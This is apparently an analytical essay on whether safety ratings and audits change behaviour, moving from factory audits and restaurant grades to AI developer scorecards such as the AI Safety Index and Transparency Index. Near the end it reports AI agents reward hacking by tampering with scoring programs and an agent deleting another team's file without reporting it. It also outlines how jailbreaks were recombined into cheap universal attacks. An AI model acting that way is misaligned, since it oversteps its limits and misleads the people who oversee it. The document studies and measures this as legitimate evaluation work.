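For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers went back to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate. The remaining factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, like the restaurant scores of exactly 90 points. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit.

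The factories with the new auditors then cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to face penalties once the regulator learned how much they polluted. Both groups of factories were subject to the same law and limits, so the difference came from how the audits worked. But the experiment changed several things about the audits at once, so it doesn't show whether changing who paid the auditor would have been enough without the repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy.

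### Which features went with real change

The table sets the six schemes side by side. For restaurants it lists only the consequence that publication added.

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who judged | Cost of a bad result | Effect on actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles grades | Yes, though display was optional in some cities | County inspectors | Lost customers | Disputed, probably small |
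| King County ratings | Yes | County inspectors | Lost customers | None detected |
| Hospital report cards | Yes | State agencies | Damaged reputation | Worse health for sicker patients |
| Responsible Care | No | The members | Very little | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| California inspections | Yes | State inspectors | Fines and orders to fix hazards | 9.4 percent fewer injuries |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Yes | Auditors assigned at random | Penalties, including closure | Less pollution |

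Making ratings or audits mandatory keeps the worst performers from opting out, but it isn't enough to improve safety. Ratings were mandatory for restaurants in King County and hospitals in New York, and neither group became measurably safer for the public. Gujarat's old audits were also mandatory and also fell short.

In the two clearest successes, an authority could punish a bad result directly. In the restaurant and hospital schemes, publication worked through customers and reputation. This is weak evidence that penalties made the difference, because the six schemes covered different industries and differed in many other ways. Penalties also depend on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator could already punish factories under the old system, but auditors reported that nearly all of them complied.

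The evidence is strongest for auditor independence, the only one of these features that researchers tested in a randomized experiment within a single industry. But the experiment also added checks on the auditors' work, so independence may not explain the whole effect. County restaurant inspectors seem to have rounded scores up even though they don't depend on restaurants for their income.

To detect any of this, researchers needed a measure of harm from outside the scheme. They used hospital records in Los Angeles and insurance claims in California, and they arranged their own measurements in King County and Gujarat. The official scores alone would make restaurant grading look like a success and Gujarat's factories look clean.

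Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit project that ranks large technology and telecommunications companies, has few of these features. Its researchers score what each company publishes about its policies on privacy and freedom of expression. Companies can't opt out of the ranking or choose their assessors, but the project can't demand internal documents or impose penalties. A company can also raise its score by publishing a policy it already follows.

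Lauren Kogen's 2022 study of the index relied on interviews. Interviews can uncover things that no hospital or emissions database would contain, such as whether a company's privacy staff used a poor ranking to win an argument with their managers, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the index's effect was. The people who know most about an index have often worked with it and want it to matter, and even a candid employee can only guess what the company would have done without it. Measuring the effect would take a difference-in-differences comparison of how ranked companies and similar unranked ones changed their handling of users' data.

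## Why some AI developers join rating schemes and others stay out

Careful drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring, while heavy polluters were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. A voluntary scheme for AI developers could attract safer or less safe companies, depending on what each expects to gain and lose by joining. A small economic model helps show the possibilities.

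### Three developers and a rating

Suppose safety is a single number, where higher is safer. A developer starts at s and can add e by making an effort, which costs it (c/2)e². The square means that each improvement costs more than the one before. A rating scheme measures safety accurately, and each point earns the developer b, for instance in extra sales. Taking part costs k, which includes staff time and the embarrassment of disclosing weaknesses. A developer that joins makes a profit of:

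b(s + e) − (c/2)e² − k

A little more effort brings in b per unit and costs ce per unit, so the developer stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. With that much effort, joining is worthwhile if:

bs + b²/(2c) ≥ k

Let b = 2, c = 4 and k = 4.5, and let three developers start at 1, 2 and 3. Any developer that joins will add 2/4 = 0.5. A developer that stays out earns nothing for extra effort, so it makes none.

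| Baseline safety | Gain before paying k | Joins at k = 4.5? | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | No | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | Yes, but only just | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | Yes | 3.5 |

After joining, the two members average 3.0 and the outsider stays at 1, a gap of 2.0. Selection accounts for 1.5 of that gap, because the members already averaged 2.5 before they joined. The incentive effect accounts for the other 0.5.

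If the cost of taking part rises to 5, the middle developer drops out. The remaining member ends at 3.5 and the two outsiders average 1.5, so the gap is still 2.0, with 0.5 from improvement and 1.5 from selection. But the total improvement has halved, from 1.0 to 0.5, and the organizers could miss this loss if they only compared members with outsiders.

Some schemes award a badge for reaching a pass mark instead of rewarding every point. Suppose the mark is 3, and the badge is worth 2 after subtracting the cost of taking part. The safest developer already qualifies, so it joins without improving. The middle one needs one more point, which costs (4/2) × 1² = 2, so the badge just covers the cost of improving. The least safe needs two points, which would cost 8, so it stays out. Members again average 3.0 against the outsider's 1, with the same split between incentive and selection, but this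 time the middle developer made the entire improvement.

If a law forced all three developers into the scheme that rewards every point, each would add 0.5, so the total improvement would be 1.5 rather than 1.0. The least safe developer would gain 2.5 at a cost of 4.5, which is why it would not have joined voluntarily. Forcing it into the badge scheme would achieve nothing unless the law also penalized failure by at least 1.5, because the badge is worth 6.5 before the cost of taking part and the effort to earn it would cost 8.

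Unlike a reward for safety, pressure to join can bring developers into a scheme without giving them more reason to become safer. If a developer loses 2 by staying out, perhaps through bad publicity, even the least safe developer will join the scheme that rewards every point. It will still add only 0.5 points, because the pressure doesn't change the reward for each extra point.

So far the safer developers have joined first because all three faced the same rewards and costs. Suppose instead that each point is worth 4 to the least safe developer, which has a terrible reputation, but only 1 to the safest, which is already trusted. The least safe developer now joins and adds a full point, the middle one joins as before, and the safest stays out. Members average 2.25 and the outsider scores 3, so the scheme looks harmful even though its members improved by 0.75 on average.

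### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on safety, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept the commitments.

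*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 52 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Companies with very different practices could all sign because signing took little effort and carried no penalty for inaction.

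The average doesn't measure the share of promises that companies kept. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, and others hardly develop models. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45 percent. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

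However, something other than signing early may explain those companies' higher scores. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and they have the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for the later group. The pattern therefore depends on six companies that differ from the rest in many ways, including how much they have to publish about their models.

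None of this shows whether signing changed anything. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, and Wang and colleagues did not score any company that had refused to sign. The automated part of their search also covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a signatory could earn points for something it did months before signing. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did differently as a result.

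### Who signed the EU Code, and who answered the survey

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers can show that they meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

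The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code by September 2026, and xAI as a signatory of only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies on the first list, which the Commission published in August 2025. When companies drop off the list, the signatories' average safety can change even if no company changes its practices.

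The nine developers in the AI Safety Index make a useful comparison, because they also had to decide whether to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The scores are the Future of Life Institute's:

| Developer | Index score | EU Code | Answered survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | All | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | All | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | All (signed by Google) | Yes |
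| Meta | 1.32 | None | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | None | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | None | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Safety chapter only | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | None | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | All | No |

Safety alone does not explain who takes part, because some developers joined one scheme and not the other. The top three in the Index joined both, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek joined neither. But Meta and Z.ai answered the survey without signing the Code, while Mistral signed the whole Code, did not answer the survey and came last in the Index. Developers that signed the whole Code average 1.8 in the Index, compared with 0.9 for those that signed none of it. There are so few developers that leaving out Mistral alone would raise the signatories' average to 2.3.

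Mistral's choices make more sense given what it stood to gain. It is a French company, so simpler compliance with European law may be worth more to it than to a Chinese or American competitor. It had less to gain from the survey. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the Index penalizes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If so, a good survey answer would have earned Mistral less than it would have earned a competitor. But a company with a bad grade could be expected to make this complaint even if it were untrue.

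Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the company refused to sign the Code because it created legal uncertainties for developers and went further than the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. The two companies' public complaints overlap too much to explain why one signed and the other refused.

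xAI's choice is odd if one assumes that companies avoid the schemes that would expose their weaknesses. It signed the chapter on safety, where the Index panel judged it to be weak, and left out transparency and copyright. It still has to comply with the law on those two subjects, and it must prove this in some other way.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, and that the higher participation "shows that they care". Companies may care more, but participation could also have risen because journalists paid more attention to the Index, which would make a good grade more valuable, or because companies had already written the policies that the survey asks about, which would make it easier to answer. In the model, a larger reward makes members try harder, while making it easier to take part only brings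 in more members. Participation has not risen at every company, and in 2026 xAI failed to submit answers for the first time.

### Points for joining

Developers can earn points in the Index just for taking part in the survey or signing the EU Code. A comparison of signatories' scores with other developers' scores will therefore partly measure who signed.

Five of the Index's 37 indicators work this way. They cover the survey, the Code, safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, a reporting scheme run by the G7 countries, and a public statement against building superintelligence too soon. All five belong to the information-sharing domain, which has ten indicators and counts for a sixth of the overall score. If panelists had weighted those ten equally, taking part in all five would have added up to 0.33 points on the four-point scale. The panelists chose their own weights,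 so nobody can work out the exact figure.

Developers that answered the survey average about 1.5 on the letter grades for the five domains that don't include points for joining, and the rest average about 0.3. This gap is as large as the published one, which roughly suggests that points for joining explain very little of the difference. The content of the answers may have mattered more, since 16 of the survey's 35 questions were about whistleblowing, which counts toward the governance grade.

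The White House scores are circular in the same way, but the effect is also small. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a government-run AI safety consortium, which raised every score equally. Seven earned another for sharing information about risks, mostly because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Each of the 30 indicators is worth 3.3 percentage points, so even several like this one could not account for the Forum's members scoring about 34 points higher than the other companies.

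### Which model gets the rating

Jin and Vasserman could limit their study to policies with one driver and one car, but most AI developers offer several models, and one model's rating may be a poor guide to the safety of the others.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, shows how large the difference can be. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes in cheating both tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

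Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. That 55-point gap is larger than the gap between the best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent. On a scorecard with one row per company, Google could rank near the top or at the bottom, depending on which of its models was used.

If a developer's customers use two such models equally often, its agents will cheat in 35.4 percent of all runs, more than four times the better model's rate. If only the better model is rated, this selection within the company can make the developer look safer than it is, even if every company takes part in the scheme.

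Some of the difference may come from progress between releases, since Neon belongs to a newer series than Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. But Faisal reports that rates within Google's Gemini 4 series alone ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The estimates are also imprecise because the test has only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which is wide enough to make the order of the leading models uncertain but can't account for a difference of 55 points.

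A developer's ranking also depends on the choice of test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If Google could have chosen both the model and the test, it might have finished near the top.

Gray Swan limits this problem by testing new releases itself and publishing every result, so a developer can't submit its best model and hide the others. But the tracker has cheating results for only 20 of the 78 models it reports on. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

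Both the Index and the White House study focus on each company's flagship model. The researchers, not the companies, chose this focus, and it is a reasonable way to compare how developers handle their most capable systems. But a flagship is usually the model a company most wants people to notice, and people may use cheaper models for much of their everyday work.

### What a good rating is worth

The size of the reward matters because a tiny reward can attract the same members as a large one. Suppose the reward per point in the original example falls from 2 to 0.2 and the cost of taking part falls from 4.5 to 0.4. The same two developers join, but each adds only 0.05. The gap is now 1.55, and the incentive effect accounts for 3 percent of it instead of 25 percent.

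Lighter regulation is the best-documented reward for joining. The European Commission (2025) told developers it invited to sign the Code that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they followed it, giving them more predictability and less paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the monetary value of this lighter regulation. The reward is more like a badge than a reward for every point, because developers benefit from following the Code but not obviously from exceeding it.

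Companies may have signed partly because of pressure. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, but others may have judged that refusing would do them more harm.

A developer can lose a government contract by restricting the use of its model for safety reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance led it to refuse unrestricted use of its model. One contract can't show how government buyers behave in general, and others may ask for good safety results.

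A good rating could also help a developer recruit staff who care about safety, or help its safety team win arguments with managers. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. That is plausible, but he runs the organization behind the survey, and there seems to be no study of how AI ratings affect hiring or internal decisions.

The evidence that ratings influence customers is no stronger. Faisal recommends Gray Swan's cheating scores to companies choosing an agent, but nobody has shown that buyers use them. Nobody has estimated how ratings affect AI developers' revenue, as Jin and Leslie did for restaurants.

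Customers probably care more about some hazards than others. A company has an obvious reason to avoid an agent that deletes its files, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make chemical weapons, because that harm would fall mostly on other people. Gray Swan tests for both, and developers may well earn more from a good score on the first test than on the second.

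## Whether AI companies changed after being rated

Nobody has measured how much a good rating earns an AI developer, but researchers can check whether companies changed after being rated. Any changes are hard to attribute to the ratings, because AI products improve quickly with or without raters and most schemes cover nearly all the well-known developers, which leaves few unrated ones for comparison. The closest to a controlled comparison is a study of an older kind of AI.

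### Three companies that were named and two that were not

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament, nearly half of whom had darker skin. Each product had its highest error rate on women with darker skin.

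In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives error rates in percent. The "gap" is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in 2018? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
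| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 |

The three named companies cut their error rates on women with darker skin by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon still misclassified 31.4 percent of these women, and Kairos 22.5 percent.

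A difference-in-differences comparison is impossible because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They may have improved just as much from an even worse start.

If Amazon had cut its error rate on darker-skinned women by 17.7 points, the smallest cut among the three named companies, it would have started at 49 percent, about as bad as random guessing. Kairos would have started at 40 percent, worse than any of the named companies' products. So Amazon, at least, almost certainly improved less than the named companies did.

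It is less certain that the audit caused the difference. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because Buolamwini and Gebru chose the three companies for their market share and influence rather than for bad results. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. IBM released its version 66 days after the auditors sent it the results, and the other two companies took about six months. But five companies can differ in many ways, and Amazon and Kairos were not chosen at random. Kairos was in the second test partly because it had responded publicly to the first, so it already knew about the problem. If it had started fixing its product as a result, the comparison understates the publicity's effect.

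The improvement also applies to only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

*Gender Shades* gave each company a single embarrassing number that its engineers could improve within months. The main AI scorecards grade companies on dozens of different things, many of which cost more to provide.

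### How average transparency rose by 21 points

In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities started the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers of foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer gets one point for each of 100 things it discloses about its main model, such as the data and energy used to build it or how the company enforces its rules for users. The Index measures openness rather than safety, so a company can earn a point by disclosing a weakness.

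The average score in 2023 was 37. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 58 about six months later, using the same 100 indicators.

Very little of that rise came from changes in which developers were rated. Eight developers appeared in both editions, and all of them improved: AI21 Labs by 50 points, Hugging Face and its partners by 32, Amazon by 29, Anthropic by 15, Stability AI by 11, Google by 7, Meta by 6 and OpenAI by 1. Their average gain was about 19 points. The other 2 points of the rise came mostly from the departure of Cohere and Inflection, which had scored below average in 2023.

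The larger problem is that the raters changed how they collected evidence. In 2023 they searched the internet for each company's disclosures, but in 2024 they asked the companies to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators. A company could use the report to point to documents the raters had missed and to publish facts for the first time.

Bommasani and colleagues found that each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which was worth 14.2 points. If the eight repeat companies were typical, new disclosures account for about 14 of the 19 points they gained. The other 5 could come from better searching, newer models or documents the companies had published in the meantime.

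Some of the new information was substantial. The software company Writer revealed how much computing power and electricity it had used to train its model, and AI21 Labs published its first model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. Several companies gained points more easily, by stating that they had not paid outside workers to label data. OpenAI's one new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

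Bommasani and colleagues modeled this comparison on the one by Raji and Buolamwini, but here the companies from the first edition had almost no lead over the newcomers. In the 2024 second edition, the eight repeat companies averaged 58.3 and the six new ones averaged 57.5. If being in the first edition had made companies more open, the repeat companies should have been further ahead.

The comparison is rough, because the newcomers had volunteered and could read the published indicators before they replied. Four of the six had also released their models' weights for anyone to download, and developers that do so tend to score higher. The Index may still have affected every developer that filled in a report, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a poor score in 2023 shamed companies into changing.

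### Why the average then fell by 17

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show a sharp drop in transparency, with the average score falling from 57.9 to 40.7. The researchers' announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentioned the change in criteria and the four new companies, but not how much of the fall came from either.

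Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Total | 498 | 443 | −55 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

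(In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 produce the average they published.)

The nine companies' own scores therefore fell by 6.1 points on average. The other 11.1 points of the decline came from changes in which companies were rated. Five developers that averaged 62.6 in 2024 were missing in 2025, and without them the 2024 average would have been 55.3 rather than 57.9. Four new companies lowered the 2025 average from 49.2 to 40.7. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

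In 2024 the raters scored only companies that agreed to submit a report, and xAI was among those they approached that did not end up in the Index. In 2025 they also scored six companies that had submitted nothing, including all four newcomers, by searching for the evidence themselves. The 2024 average was therefore high partly because of selection, and the 2025 average probably represents the industry better. Because coverage improved, the drop between the two averages is not good evidence that companies behaved worse.

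### What the remaining six points mean

Even the fall of 6.1 points is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the raters adapted the other 36 from old ones. Many became harder to meet. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained into the model in the later stages of development. A few became easier, for instance by asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Nobody can tell from the totals how much a company's score would have changed if its practices had stayed the same.

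The raters also gathered evidence differently for two of the nine companies. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the raters wrote the first drafts for them in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25. Part of that gap is probably selection, because the companies that submitted reports also did better on six indicators that anyone could check from public material. But who prepares the report can also affect the score a lot, because some facts, such as how a company organizes its staff, are almost impossible to find unless the company supplies them.

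The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025. Leaving out the other two may be too generous, since declining to write a report is itself a way of being less open. Mistral also changed in a way that would be clear under any scoring method. In 2024 the raters assessed it on a model that anyone could download, but in 2025 its main model was closed.

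Individual disclosures are better evidence of decline than the average score, because stricter criteria can't explain why a company stopped disclosing what it used to disclose. AI21 Labs revealed the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2.

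Some companies became more secretive, and two became much more open. The typical company probably changed little, since the median change among the nine was a fall of 6 points on a harder set of questions.

### Did the Transparency Index cause any improvement?

The raters believe the Index changed companies' behavior. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it "likely contributes to these improvements", but acknowledged that explaining why companies change their behavior is notoriously difficult. They expected publicity to bring pressure from customers, journalists and governments, and clear targets to help employees who were already arguing for more openness. In 2025, Wan and colleagues cited AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM as evidence that an index can influence companies as well as measure them.

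The raters' best evidence comes from the period when they were preparing each edition. In 2024, the new disclosures appeared in reports that companies wrote at the raters' request. In 2025, the raters sent each company a draft score and invited a response. Companies then clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. Outside events are unlikely to explain the rise, because the companies, models and questions stayed the same and only a few weeks passed. However, some of the increase came from correcting the raters' mistakes, and some came from companies explaining more clearly what they had already published.

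IBM's score of 95, the highest in the Index's history, also reflects the raters' influence. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of examples the raters had supplied. IBM is unlikely to have published the same document without the Index.

But IBM may have been unusually ready to respond. It sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and it advertises its models as trustworthy. The top three companies in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, and some developers told the raters in 2024 that they took part because customers were asking about transparency. This looks like selection on responsiveness, with the Index having the largest effect on companies that had other reasons to respond. Amazon is a partial exception, since it also sells its models mainly to businesses but scored only 39.

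For most others, the incentive seems to have been weak. The raters approached 19 companies in 2024, and 14 submitted reports. In 2025 they approached 23, and only 7 submitted them, all of which had taken part before. One company that declined said its team was too busy. A prominent company that stayed out was still scored, but gave up the chance to raise its score by supplying evidence. Several evidently thought the extra points were not worth the work.

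The six companies in all three editions did not raise their scores steadily over two years of public scoring. Their average rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025. Almost all of the net gain came from AI21 Labs, which went from 25 to 66. The other five averaged 38.0 in 2023 and 38.4 in 2025. Amazon and Anthropic gained, Google ended about level, and Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among the six to last and second to last. If the new indicators were harder, companies with level scores may still have improved.

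The 2025 Index may well have prompted some companies to disclose how they protect their model weights, but the available totals can't show how many. In the earlier study of the White House commitments, only 5 of 16 companies had published anything on the subject. In the Index, 8 of 13 had, and its raters, Wan and colleagues, attribute the more positive result to new disclosures that the Index prompted. But only six companies were in both studies, so the comparison is mostly between different companies, and the two groups of researchers applied different standards.

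Any incentive effect is also an effect on disclosure. A company that describes its safety tests for the first time may not have run any new ones. Publication may lead to safer models later, if outsiders find flaws in the tests and the company fixes them, but the Index doesn't measure that.

### The AI Safety Index from winter to summer

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring safety, because its panel grades what companies do as well as what they publish. The fourth edition, from Summer 2026, lists each developer's previous letter grade next to the new one.

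Letter grades are coarse, but they put limits on how much each score can have changed. A C+ means a score from 2.3 up to 2.7, a C from 2.0 up to 2.3, a D from 1.0 up to 1.3, and a D− from 0.7 up to 1.0. Anything lower is an F. If the same cutoffs applied in Winter 2025, the changes must lie within these ranges:

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
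| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | −0.04 to +0.36 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | −0.42 to −0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | −0.29 to +0.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | +0.02 to +0.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | −0.42 to −0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | −0.13 to +0.17 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | −0.65 to −0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | −0.83 to −0.53 |

OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 points short of a C+, so the score may hardly have changed. The Future of Life Institute lists the 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text. The gain in Meta's score could be just as small. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to be explained by where the grade cutoffs lie.

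The eight developers' average fell by between 0.02 and 0.35 points. Mistral had no grade in the previous edition, so comparisons of the two editions' averages should exclude it. It entered in last place with 0.33 and lowered the overall average by another 0.12 points.

The Future of Life Institute's indicators changed much less than those of the Transparency Index. The institute kept 35 and added two, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Both belong to the domain on current harms, which counts for a sixth of the overall score. These additions cannot by themselves explain DeepSeek's fall. For that domain alone to lower the overall score by 0.53, its grade would have to drop by 3.2 points. DeepSeek still had a D− there, so its grade in the previous edition would have had to be close to an A.

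Changes in the panel are harder to rule out. One of the seven reviewers was new. If the new reviewer graded every company one full letter lower than their predecessor, all the scores would drop by about 0.14. That could lower several companies' grades even if none of the companies had changed. The effect could be larger within a domain, because not every reviewer grades every domain. But a stricter panel would lower every company's score, so it would not explain why Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

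Meta and xAI probably moved in opposite directions, at least in the evidence they gave the reviewers. Meta ran more tests and published a more detailed safety framework, a document explaining how it will identify and control severe risks. xAI stopped answering the survey, so the reviewers had less to give it credit for. They also criticized xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors.

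None of this shows that the Index made Meta safer. Meta was one of five developers that published or updated safety frameworks as deadlines under European and American laws approached. Legal pressure explains a new framework at least as well as a D in the previous edition does. There is also no comparison group, because the developers outside the Index are mostly smaller or less advanced, and nobody has graded them on the same 37 indicators.

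### Promises that the leaders withdrew

The top four developers in the Index were weakening one of their most important promises while the panel was grading them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each committed in some form to pause work on a model if it came too close to a dangerous threshold, whatever their competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped that commitment.

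Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without similar protections. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect abandoned the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

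This had very little effect on Anthropic's rating in the Index. Its overall grade stayed at C+, and its score fell by at most 0.04, if at all. Anthropic also kept the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−, because reviewers still found its framework the most detailed.

Even a harsher panel could not have imposed a large penalty, because safety frameworks are one of six equally weighted domains. Cutting Anthropic's grade in that domain from B− to C would have lowered its overall score by about 0.12 points, and it would still have come first. A developer that pauses alone could lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor that carries on, so losing a tenth of a point is unlikely to determine whether it pauses.

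The Index may have had an effect despite these reversals. Without it, the companies might have withdrawn their promises sooner or more quietly, and there is no unrated group of leading developers to compare them with. The promises may also never have been worth much. A company can score well for pledging to do something that would hurt its business, as long as it never has to do it. If Anthropic would not have paused alone anyway, withdrawing the pledge made its framework look worse without making its models more dangerous.

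The companies' public statements suggest that competition is the main obstacle. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But their support was conditional on other leading developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A scorecard that grades companies individually can't meet that condition.

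### A price for breaking each model's safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has begun publishing a rating that would be easier to follow over time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards of four leading models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) into parts and used software to recombine the parts into many attacks. It sent the models several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The score is the estimated cost of finding one.

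FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every area, for xAI's Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58. A jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would probably cost more than $14,000.

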